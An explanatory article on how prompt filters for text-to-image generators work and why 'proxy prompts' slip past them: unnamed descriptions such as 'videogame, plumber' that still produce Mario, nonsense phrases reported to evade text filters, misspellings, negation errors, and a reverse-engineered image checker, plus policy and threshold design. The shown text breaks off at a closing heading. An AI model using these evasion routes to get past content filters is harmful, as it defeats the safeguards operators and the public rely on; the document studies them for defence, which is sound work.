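# Prompt filters for text-to-image models and the proxy prompts that evade them

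## How an image generator reads a prompt and where the filter sits

A text-to-image model (the generator, from here on) draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It learns the link between words and pictures from enormous collections of captioned images, many of them from the web. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its image tools were producing 4 billion pictures a week.

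Companies that offer image generators to the public forbid some kinds of pictures, such as gore and sexual images, and enforce the ban with automatic checks. A prompt filter allows or blocks a request based on its prompt, while an image checker examines the finished picture before the user gets it. Filtering prompts is harder because the ban applies to pictures, but the filter checks only words. A proxy prompt is a harmless-looking prompt that can lead the generator to draw forbidden content without naming it.

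### From prompt to picture

Some text-to-image systems rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a module in Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0, the Prompt Enhancer, that turns a short request into a longer and more specific one. Given "a red fox asleep on a blue sofa", it might add afternoon light and specify the sofa's fabric. *Lens* (2026) describes a generator of the same name with the same kind of module, called the Reasoner, which an operator can swap without retraining the rest of the system. A filter that checks only what the user typed therefore misses the rewritten text that guides the image.

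The generator splits the text it receives into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "fox" is usually one token, while an unusual name may break into several. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes prompts of up to about a thousand tokens, enough for the full text of a poster.

The tokens go into the text encoder, which turns them into embeddings that steer the picture. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a prompt or a picture, and things with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts pictures, as its text encoder. The Qwen team kept it frozen, so its internal settings didn't change while the team trained the rest of the system. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that the previous version represents the prompt with the values in the last layer of its language model. In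 a model of this kind, the list for "sofa" also reflects the word "blue" that came before it.

The generator works on a latent rather than on pixels. The latent is a compressed form of the picture, and it stays noisy until generation ends. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining position. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture therefore becomes a 64 by 64 grid with about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth of the 3.1 million colour values in the original.

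The latent starts as pure random noise. A large neural network then removes the noise step by step, and it can do so because of how its makers trained it. They took the latent of a real picture and mixed it with noise in some proportion t:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The mixture is all noise at t = 1 and the clean picture at t = 0. The network learned to predict the direction from picture to noise, given the mixture, t and the embeddings of the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts at t = 1, takes a small step against the predicted direction, predicts again and repeats. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the whole Qwen-Image family in these terms. The full version of Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps, and a faster copy trained to imitate it takes 4. When the latent is clean, a decoder turns it into the pixels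 of the fox picture.

Older generators differ in detail. Stable Diffusion, the open model that Stability AI released in 2022, predicts the noise itself and subtracts a portion of it at each step (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Disciplined Diffusion*, 2026). Other generators do not denoise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built directly into a language model as autoregressive, meaning that the model produces a picture as a sequence and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. A prompt filter can be placed in front of either kind of generator, but a check that reads the latent as it forms works only with a generator that has one.

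### Guidance: two predictions at every step

Left to itself, a denoising network follows the prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the network makes two predictions from the same noisy latent, one with the prompt and one with an empty placeholder in its place. The difference between them is the prompt's own contribution, and the generator exaggerates it:

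guided prediction = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.6 with the fox prompt and 0.4 without it. At w = 4 the generator uses 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4. A higher w gives pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less. One network can make both predictions because its training included examples with and without prompts; the Qwen team left out the prompt in a tenth of the training examples.

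Guidance amplifies whatever the network has learned to associate with the prompt, including things no word in the prompt refers to. It also takes a lot of computation. With two predictions per step, a 40-step generator runs its network 80 times for one picture.

### CLIP and its successors

Stable Diffusion used a different sort of text encoder, CLIP, which many filters also rely on. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million captioned images (*oboro*, 2025). Training pushed the embeddings of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart, so that the embeddings could be used to tell which caption in a batch belonged to which image. As a result, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up near each other in a shared space. The standard measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine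 of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP handles syntax poorly, so two later generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, added T5, a language model that does better with requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. More recent systems, including Qwen-Image, have replaced the classic encoders with large language models, a trend that *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) traces. One attraction of language models is that they can train on text without pictures, which *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) notes can be ten times as plentiful as captioned images. Its own generator still kept a CLIP encoder because CLIP's training resembles the task of generating images. The largest language model is also not always the best choice. When *i1* (2026) compared encoders within one set-up, descendants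 of T5 beat both the CLIP-style encoders and the representative ordinary chat models.

With a strong language model as its encoder, a generator trained only on English captions also accepts prompts in other languages. *Lens* counts this as a benefit, but it means that an English-only filter covers only some of the prompts the generator accepts.

It is less clear how much of the prompt's interpretation happens in the text encoder. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaced the usual context-rich embeddings with simpler ones that represented each word separately and added only its position in the prompt. Picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt held up, and the paper concludes that the image model does most of the linguistic decoding. This is in some tension with the gains *Lens* reports from stronger encoders, but both may be true, since an encoder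 can speed up training or add languages without interpreting the prompt. If the conclusion is even partly right, a filter that inspects the text encoder's output does so before much of the interpretation has happened.

### Where the checks sit

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of generators, notes that services commonly use both text filters and image filters. With both in place the rule for what a user receives is short. Write x for the prompt, G(x) for the picture the generator draws from it, and F(x) for the verdict of the prompt filter, where 1 means "flag" and 0 means "let through". The service then returns:

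- nothing, if F(x) = 1;
- nothing, if F(x) = 0 but the image checker flags G(x);
- the picture G(x), if F(x) = 0 and the image checker lets G(x) through.

In the first case the generator never runs, while in the second it runs and the service discards the result. G(x) also depends on the random noise the latent starts from, which the notation omits, so the same prompt yields a different picture each time. The prompt filter therefore makes one decision for all the pictures a prompt could produce, while the image checker evaluates each picture separately.

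A live service has more layers than this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes three checks. A language model checks the request against policy before anything reaches the image system. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and content policy, monitors all text and pictures that go into the image generator, and also examines the finished picture. The first two checks serve as F, but they can also look at pictures a user uploads for editing. Detectors that read the latent while the picture is forming sit between the filter and the checker.

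OpenAI tested the whole arrangement on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the more detailed of its two generators, 77.0 per cent of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the checks blocked 21.9 per cent, and a forbidden picture got through in 1.09 per cent. For sexual content, 10.4 per cent led to a harmless picture and 89.1 per cent were blocked. These figures are useful to a user of the service but much less useful for judging a prompt filter, because the blocked share combines requests stopped at the prompt with pictures stopped by the image checker. With a good image checker, the blocked share could be high even if the prompt filter did nothing.

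### The original image checker

The best-known image checker came with Stable Diffusion in 2022. It had little documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how it works from the code. The checker runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder and compares the resulting embedding with the stored text embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. The comparison is possible because CLIP puts words and pictures in the same space. Each concept has its own threshold, and if the picture's cosine similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. The checker also stores three concepts to do with children, and it lowers the thresholds for the other 17 if the picture is close to one of them.

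According to the model card on DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* page, the developers published the embeddings but withheld the words behind them to make the checker harder to reverse-engineer. Rando and colleagues recovered the words. All 17 concerned sex and nudity, so the checker had never covered violence, and a business building on Stable Diffusion could not learn this from the documentation.

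The checker also blocked pictures it should have allowed. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blacked out 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or "a man". The difference arose because CLIP's space happened to place pictures of Trump close to a forbidden concept, not because of anything in the policy. The engineer Vicki Boykis (2022) got a black image when she asked for dolphins. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of how to make generators produce fewer offensive pictures, left the checker out of its measurements because of its high rate of false alarms, though it judged the tool good enough for warning users.

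### Thresholds and the two error rates

Most automatic prompt and image filters compute a score and flag the input if the score is above a threshold. The score can be a probability or a similarity, and its scale is specific to the filter. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters, ran one text classifier at a threshold of 0.5 and another filter, Latent Guard, at 9.0131, but these numbers don't show which of the two is stricter.

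Two rates describe a filter's performance. The true positive rate is the share of unsafe prompts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. In a test with 200 unsafe prompts and 800 harmless ones, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 might flag 180 of the unsafe prompts and 40 of the harmless ones, for a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. At a threshold of 0.8 it might flag 140 and 8, which lowers the rates to 70 per cent and 1 per cent. The filter now misses 40 more unsafe prompts and raises 32 fewer false alarms, but it is no better or worse at telling the two groups apart. Whether the higher threshold is preferable depends on what the missed prompts would have produced. A true positive rate is of little use without the false positive rate, since a filter that flags every prompt has a true positive rate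 of 100 per cent.

### Why check the prompt at all

Checking the image provides better evidence than checking the prompt, because the image is what the policy forbids. This raises the question of why services check prompts at all.

One reason to check the prompt before generating a picture is cost. A prompt check can take a single pass through a modest network, while a 40-step picture with guidance takes 80 passes through a very large one. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices as $5 per million tokens of text input and $30 per million tokens of image output. Prices are not costs, but these clearly suggest that generating images is more expensive than reading text. At 4 billion pictures a week, throwing away one finished picture in a hundred would waste 40 million a week. The service pays for the prompt filter on every request but saves money only on the ones it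 blocks, so the net saving is smaller when the filter is itself a large language model or the generator needs only 4 steps.

Speed is the second consideration. OpenAI says the faster of its 2.6 models takes at least six seconds to produce a low-quality picture. A user whose request will fail would rather be told immediately than wait for a picture that never appears.

Third, a service can explain a refusal based on words. It can name the rule at issue, and sometimes the phrase, so the user can rephrase. Boykis, by contrast, got a black rectangle, and the tutorial in use at the time advised changing the prompt or trying another random seed, which left users to guess what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues object that even a bare yes or no helps an attacker find the filter's boundary, and a reason gives away more. But for the far larger number of people with harmless requests, such as pictures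 of dolphins, an explanation makes clear that a rule blocked the image and the system didn't malfunction.

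## Why a filter that reads like a person misses what the generator has learned

A prompt filter saves a service money only if the prompt reliably indicates what the picture will show. It usually does, as when a prompt about dolphins produces a picture of dolphins. But the generator learned which pictures go with which captions rather than what words mean to people, and some of the associations it learned would surprise a reader. A filter that interprets a prompt as a person would can therefore be wrong about the picture.

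### The filter-generator gap

For a forbidden concept c and a prompt x, compare two numbers between 0 and 1:

- f(c, x), the probability, in the filter's estimate, that x asks for c;
- g(c, x), the share of the generator's pictures from x that show c.

The filter-generator gap is g(c, x) − f(c, x), where f(c, x) is how strongly the filter associates the prompt x with a forbidden concept c, and g(c, x) is how strongly the generator does. A proxy prompt has a low f and a high g, so it passes the filter and the generator produces an image of the forbidden concept.

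Suppose a service forbids pictures of Mario, the plumber from Nintendo's video games, and uses a filter that tolerates spelling mistakes. With invented numbers, three prompts might come out like this:

| Prompt | f | g | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario's name | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| "A video game plumber" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mario's name, misspelt | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The filter blocks a person's name, and the generator would produce a picture of that person from it. A description that passes the filter but still produces that person is a proxy prompt. The service also refuses a misspelling of the name, even though the generator would mostly have produced somebody else.

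The gap depends on both the filter and the generator, so an operator who replaces the generator and keeps the filter has to measure it again. The operator has to generate images to work out g, since the prompt's words alone aren't enough, and needs several per prompt because each image starts from different noise.

### A character described but not named

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often generators draw a protected character that the prompt doesn't name. It tested 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, mostly on an open generator called Playground v2.5. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read pictures, judged whether each result showed a copyrighted character. On a sample of 200 pictures, it matched the majority verdict of six human annotators 82.5 per cent of the time.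 The counts are therefore approximate, though the larger differences should hold despite the errors.

| What the prompt contained | Characters recognised, out of 50 (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| The character's name | 30.3 |
| A description of about 60 words, without the name | 21.0 |
| 5 words that often share a caption with the name | 19.7 |
| 20 selected keywords, without the name | 28.0 |

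Even prompts that used the character's name produced only 30 of the 50 characters, so 30 is a fairer baseline than 50. Prompts of 20 keywords produced about nine tenths as many characters as the name did, and prompts of five words produced about two thirds as many. Sometimes two words were enough, and "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. DALL·E 3, then OpenAI's generator, refused prompts that named the characters but still drew some of them from descriptions.

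The effect persists in newer systems. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 generators in March 2026 with 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Averaged over all 14, about half of the prompts with a name produced something recognisable, against 27 to 28 per cent of those without one. The systems refused only 7 to 8 per cent of the prompts without a name. (How individual services fare is a matter for the next section.)

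These figures are rougher than the earlier ones. The model that judged the pictures was right only 67.7 per cent of the time on a separate test set. A small language model wrote the descriptions, and some were poor, such as one that gives Wonder Woman golden hair. Better descriptions might have produced more recognisable pictures.

### Links learned from captions

A person reads "video game plumber" as a description that could fit many characters, but in the generator's training data those words almost always accompany pictures of Mario. Suppose 1,000 training captions mention both video games and plumbers, and 950 of their pictures show Mario. A generator that has learned those proportions will draw Mario about 95% of the time, and guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, may raise that share. A few words are enough to produce a particular character when most of the training pictures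 that match them show that character.

He and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared words from different sources. Words that often share a caption with the character's name in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, generally worked better than words that appear near the name in collections of plain text or words that a language model ranked as most typical of the character. This is a problem for a filter that has learned only from plain text, because the links that matter are the ones in the captions, and plain text may contain the same links in different strengths.

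Misspellings also affect people and generators differently. When He and colleagues changed one random letter in each name, Playground v2.5 drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three changed letters it drew one. Extra words such as "dancing" made little difference. A person easily recognizes a name with one wrong letter, but few captions contain that particular misspelling, so the generator has had little chance to learn to connect it with the character. A filter that corrects spelling will therefore block some prompts from which this generator would not have drawn the character.

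In the tests by Hoag and colleagues, the more popular characters, people and brands appeared in the output 1.7 times as often as the less popular ones, but refusals were only 1.2 times as frequent. Part of the difference in appearances may arise because the model that judged the pictures would also recognise famous faces more readily.

A generator can still produce a character after the name is removed from the prompt, because it has learned to associate other words with that character. He et al. had GPT-4 rewrite prompts that named a character, under instructions modelled on those DALL·E 3 uses to avoid copyrighted characters, and the number of characters generated fell from 30 to 14. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of the five caption words most strongly associated with it, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't. The number fell to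 about 4 only when they also steered the generator away from the name and the associated words.

### Links the text encoder brings with it

The generator's makers usually use a text encoder that was already trained on data they didn't choose, so it can bring in associations that the generator's own training pictures would never have supplied. An encoder that is a language model, for instance, learned from enormous amounts of text, in which plumbers, red caps and video games appear together without any picture.

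A possible case is CommonCanvas-XL-C, a generator trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that it draws recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man when the user names them. The encoder could have contributed, but the paper also prints training pictures that it labels as Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse. A generator might learn what Spider-Man looks like from an openly licensed photograph of somebody in a costume, so the case doesn't settle where the knowledge came from.

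A word's links to different meanings can also affect the same picture. A person who reads an ambiguous word settles on one meaning, but *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) showed that DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 generator, sometimes drew both. A prompt containing "bat", for example, could produce an animal and a piece of sports equipment in the same picture. A filter that considers only the harmless meaning, as a sensible reader would, does not account for the other one.

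Daras and Dimakis (2022) caused a good deal of argument when they reported, in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, that certain nonsense phrases made DALL·E 2 draw particular things. One phrase produced birds fairly reliably. Another produced bugs or pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. They called this a hidden vocabulary and warned that such phrases might get past text filters.

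Critics objected that a few erratic phrases didn't amount to a language, and the paper's own caveats partly support them. The phrase for birds sometimes produced flying insects when the prompt asked for a different style, and finding dependable phrases took a lot of trial and error. Daras and Dimakis suspected that CLIP just happened to give the nonsense an embedding close to that of "bird". That would still be a gap between filter and generator, since the generator would draw a bird from a phrase that means nothing to a reader. But it is weak evidence about today's generators, many of which use other encoders, and a filter can flag gibberish much more easily than an ordinary description of a plumber.

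### Word order and negation

Researchers describe CLIP's trouble with syntax as bag-of-words behavior, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) defines as treating a text or a picture as an unordered set of concepts. A pure bag-of-words model would give "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" the same embedding because they contain the same words, even though they should produce different pictures.

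The standard test of this, Winoground, uses pairs of pictures and pairs of captions that differ only in word order. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), CLIP-type models match the captions to the right pictures only slightly more often than chance. They are weak mainly at comparing text with pictures. As the title of the bag-of-words paper indicates, CLIP does better within one medium, so a filter that compares a prompt with stored phrases may handle word order better than one that compares it with pictures.

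Negation causes similar trouble. *Know "No" Better* (2025) tested generators with 107 prompts such as "a man not wearing a hat". It checked each picture with two questions, in this case whether it showed a man and whether he was wearing a hat. On another benchmark, *TNG-CLIP* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 32.6 per cent of negated prompts right and its larger successor, SDXL, got 27.5 per cent. Swapping in a CLIP text encoder with extra training on negation raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score to 45.7 per cent, so the original encoder caused at least part of the problem.

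If a policy forbade hats, a careful reader would pass a prompt for "a man who is not wearing a hat", but an older generator would often draw the hat anyway. A filter that ignored "not" and reacted to "hat" would do better here, though only by misreading the prompt. With a generator that handles negation properly, the same filter would block harmless requests.

CLIP does retain some information about negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined the text encoder's activations layer by layer. At the fourth layer, a simple linear classifier could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99 per cent accuracy in all three CLIP models tested. The signal was clearer in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. A filter that uses the encoder's activations (covered in a later section) could therefore give different results depending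 on the layer it uses.

Newer generators don't share all of CLIP's weaknesses. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* replaced the usual embeddings with simpler ones for each word and its position, and compared two designs for the image network. Older generators such as SDXL use a U-Net, a network that processes the picture at several resolutions, while newer ones such as FLUX use a transformer, the design behind language models. The paper tested both designs with the same T5 encoder. An automatic judge rated the transformer's pictures at least as good with the simple embeddings as with the full ones in 67.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 26.3 per cent for the U-Net. The transformer can evidently work out for itself how the words in a prompt relate, such as which box goes on top.

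Early Stable Diffusion models muddled word order, so a filter that read the prompt correctly could misjudge the picture. With a recent transformer model, it may instead be a CLIP-based filter that confuses the two stacks of boxes.

### A filter smaller than the generator

A prompt filter is much less useful if it takes a lot of compute to run, but the text encoders it has to match have grown much larger. The CLIP encoder in many earlier systems has about 124 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives 4.7 billion for the T5-XXL encoder and tests language models with 7 to 9 billion. FLUX.2 can use a version of the language model Mistral with about 24 billion. A filter built on the CLIP encoder would have about a two-hundredth as many parameters as that version of Mistral, and the generator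 also has a separate network that draws the picture. Minor characters and obscure symbols are probably the first things a small filter fails to recognize.

A filter that uses a small model can still work well, though. He et al. tested two ways of detecting descriptions of copyrighted characters, using 200 such descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts. The first used a language model to classify whether the text resembled any copyrighted character, and had a true positive rate of 93.7 per cent and a false positive rate of 3.3 per cent. The second compared the prompt's embedding with a database of character descriptions and flagged close matches. It used a small embedding model but did nearly as well, with rates of 91.3 and 4.4 per cent.

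So a filter can close much of the gap if it already contains the relevant knowledge, or if somebody writes the concept down in advance. But the test was fairly easy. It used descriptions, which contain many clues, rather than two-word prompts, and its ordinary prompts came from a collection chosen because they were unlikely to raise copyright problems. A harder test would include many ordinary prompts about plumbers other than Mario. The database also works only for the concepts in it, and the generator has learned links that nobody has listed.

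### Training without the unsafe pictures

If the gap came only from forbidden pictures in the training data, removing them should close it. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* by training the same generator several times on different data.

The experiment started from 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other generators. LlavaGuard, a model that rates pictures for safety, flagged 96,000 of them as unsafe, or 1.2 per cent. One version of the training data left these out, and two others repeated them until they made up 5 and 9.6 per cent of the data. Everything else stayed the same, including the text encoder, T5-Gemma. Each trained generator then produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts in nine unsafe categories such as violence and nudity. LlavaGuard also rated these pictures.

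| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

A larger share of unsafe pictures in the training data led to more unsafe outputs, with little further increase above 5 per cent. Three other safety classifiers gave different rates but showed the same pattern. Friedrich and colleagues also trained the models with 0 and 1.2 per cent unsafe pictures five times each, and the difference persisted, with averages of 17.7 and 21.8 per cent unsafe outputs respectively.

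In the second row, the 96,000 flagged training pictures account for about 4 percentage points of the 20.6 per cent of generated pictures that were unsafe. The generator already produced 16.6 per cent unsafe pictures without any flagged training data, and nine tenths of the test prompts were unsafe. The paper's description of this row as a 17-fold amplification, from 1.2 per cent in to 20.6 per cent out, is therefore misleading.

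The rate of unsafe outputs depended on the proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data, not their number. When the same 96,000 pictures made up 9.6 per cent of a collection of one million, 26.2 per cent of outputs were unsafe. Doubling the training time at a fixed proportion of 0.6 per cent raised the rate only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent. A category's share of the unsafe pictures also poorly predicted its effect. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of them but added only 0.8 points to the output rate at the original 1.2 per cent, while nudity made up 27.9 per cent and added 1.8 points.

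All the generators produced about 1 per cent unsafe pictures on harmless prompts, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to noise in the classifier. A generator can therefore have learned a great deal about forbidden pictures and show almost no sign of it in ordinary use. This suggests that a sample of everyday prompts will contain few proxy prompts, and that a clean result on such a sample is weak evidence that a filter works. However, the experiment doesn't measure proxy prompts directly, because it breaks down results by category of harm, not by whether the prompt names the forbidden thing.

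### The floor at zero

The 16.6 per cent at zero is harder to explain. Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed in the training data seem to account for little of it. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, discarding another 14.7 per cent, the rate fell only to 13.6 per cent. The use of pictures made by other generators doesn't seem to be the cause either, since training on 1.5 million real web images, again without those that LlavaGuard flagged, raised the rate to 23.1 per cent.

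The text encoder clearly affects the rate. With the unsafe pictures removed, the rate was 16.6 per cent with T5-Gemma, 14.7 per cent with CLIP and 9.6 per cent with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training to suppress unsafe concepts. The paper reports a cut of 42 per cent by comparing SafeCLIP with T5-Gemma, but ordinary CLIP is the closer comparison because it has the same architecture. Against CLIP, the cut is about a third, which is still large for a change that doesn't alter the training pictures.

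In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the floor to the encoder's pretraining, but the revised version no longer does. They had looked for a single direction in the embeddings that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, and removed it during image generation. The unsafe rate on a smaller set of prompts did not improve, going from 15.6 to 16.8 per cent. This rules out one simple account of how the encoder contributes, but the encoder may still contribute through links spread over many directions, and the SafeCLIP result is hard to explain without it.

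The revised paper points instead to the image network's ability to combine harmless parts. A generator can draw a red fox asleep on a blue sofa without having been trained on such a picture, provided its training pictures include foxes, sofas and sleeping animals. It could likewise assemble a forbidden scene from training pictures that are each acceptable. If so, no amount of cleaning the training data would remove this ability, since it is the same one that makes the generator useful. But the paper reaches this explanation by elimination. The experiment did not test whether removing particular parts made particular combinations disappear. Some of the floor may also be false alarms, since the four classifiers' estimates of it range from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent.

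Chance also affects whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 of the test prompts and generated 16 pictures from each, using the generator trained on no flagged pictures. For 57 per cent of the prompts all the pictures were safe, for 2 per cent all were unsafe, and for 40 per cent there was a mix. So g, as defined above, often has an intermediate value.

Further training can make even a clean generator less safe. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the cleanest generator further on about 3,100 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers rated safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. They suspect that the extra training made the generator more capable and realistic in general. An operator who fine-tunes a model to produce more attractive pictures may therefore have to retest the filter, even if the new training pictures are all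 safe.

### Do language models as text encoders help?

*GRAN-TED* (2025) explains that the language models many recent generators use as text encoders are better than CLIP and T5 at following instructions and at combining objects and properties. This should narrow the gap between filter and generator in one way, because an encoder that interprets "not wearing a hat" as a person would is easier for a filter to predict.

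But a language model used as the text encoder can also infer things the prompt leaves out. A well-read person asked for the national animal of Scotland thinks of a unicorn. If the generator makes the same inference, a filter meant to block unicorns has to make it too. As the encoder's general knowledge grows, more indirect prompts work, and a small filter misses more of them.

It is less certain how much of that knowledge reaches the picture. According to *Think-Then-Generate* (2026), generators typically keep the language model frozen and use it only to supply embeddings, not to reason. In the comparison of language-model encoders mentioned above, using only the last layer gave worse results than T5. FLUX.2, which has a language model as its encoder, often did well with embeddings that represented each word separately, so it may leave much of what the encoder has learned unused.

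*No Safe Dose* provides only weak evidence for this. Generators using T5-Gemma, a text encoder derived from a language model, produced slightly more unsafe pictures than those using CLIP, but the two-point difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. In the paper's tests of 17 open generators released between 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Better encoders could be one reason, but so could better image networks or looser selection of training data.

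*Think-Then-Generate* goes further by training the language model to reason about the prompt and rewrite it before the image network receives it. A filter that checks only the user's words misses these inferences, as it would miss any rewriting. But they are easier to check than inferences passed on as embeddings, because "unicorn" now appears in the rewritten prompt, where even a simple filter can find it.

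Caption links are harder to catch, because the rewritten prompt may not name anything either. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 replaced "Mario" with a description of a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. The description omits the name but keeps most of what makes a generator draw Mario.

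## Deciding what to block and whom the filter must stop

Before designing a filter, a service needs a policy on whether to refuse prompts like GPT-4's description of a moustached man in a red cap and blue overalls. It also needs a threat model, which specifies how determined a user the filter must stop. A builder who skips these decisions still makes them by accident, through the choice of training examples and threshold.

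### Words, intent or picture

A rule against Mario could forbid prompts that contain his name, requests from people who want a picture of him, or pictures that show him. When a user asks for Mario by name, all three versions usually block the request, so the difference is easy to overlook until someone uses a proxy prompt.

The prompt "a video game plumber" produces Mario but contains no forbidden word, so under a rule about words the filter is right to pass it. Under a rule about intent, the answer depends on the user, but the filter receives only the prompt, and a child inventing a character can type the same four words as a seller who wants Mario on T-shirts. Only a rule about the picture treats the image of Mario as a failure in both cases. That rule also allows a misspelt name if the generator mostly draws someone else in response.

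A service that wants to stop proxy prompts therefore has to write its policy about pictures and use the prompt filter to predict what picture a prompt will produce. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a move in this direction in the company's testing, from matching content against a list of categories to judging the risk of a harmful output.

A filter can't check whether someone consented to a picture, because neither the prompt nor the picture contains that fact. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to edit pictures of real people without those people's explicit consent. To enforce such a rule, a service has to ask the user about consent or refuse even pictures whose subjects agreed to them.

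### How severe and how often

A policy also has to define what each blocked concept covers. "No violence" could rule out a cartoon cat hit with a frying pan. In October 2026 the Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked several chatbots to edit an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab but declined to remove a woman's dress. Both services evidently used bare skin as the limit, although losing a hijab is a serious exposure for many women who wear one. A builder who adopts a ready-made category such as "nudity" also accepts its judgement about what counts as exposure.

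People disagree about severity even when they use the same scale. In *RISE*, a study from the firm White Circle, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) had members of their own team sort about 1,300 generated pictures into no or weak violation, borderline and explicit. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 to 0.38 for graphic violence, self-injury, hate and suicide. A filter trained on labels like these learns an unclear boundary, so it helps to write the criteria, have several people apply them to the same pictures, and rewrite any criteria that cause disagreement.

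A rule about pictures also needs a limit on g, the share of a prompt's pictures that are forbidden. The service refuses any prompt that reaches this limit. Suppose a prompt produces Mario one time in ten and the service returns four pictures per request. The chance that at least one shows him is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. An operator might accept that risk for Mario but set a far lower limit for gore. The limit can be higher if a good image checker runs after the filter, because the checker removes some of the forbidden pictures that the filter lets through.

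### The lookalike

Protected characters are the hardest case because reasonable policies differ. One operator may forbid only the name, arguing that nobody owns moustaches or overalls and that a filter shouldn't block people who want an ordinary plumber. Another may forbid any picture that people recognise as Mario, citing He and colleagues, who found that descriptions without a name often produced the character himself and not just something like him. A customer who only wanted a plumber then receives a picture they may not be able to use.

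The same filter can score differently depending on which policy it is judged against. If it passes 100 prompts that describe protected characters without naming them, and those prompts usually produce the characters, it has made no mistake under a policy of blocking only prompts that name a character. Its true positive rate on those prompts is zero if the policy is to block prompts that usually produce one.

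The second policy also has to define "recognise". One workable test is to show the picture, without its prompt, to several people who know the character, ask who it is and go by the majority. The answers may split evenly if the plumber has a grey beard and green dungarees, so the policy should also cover ties. Whether a court would find infringement is a separate question that a filter cannot answer.

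### What the services publish

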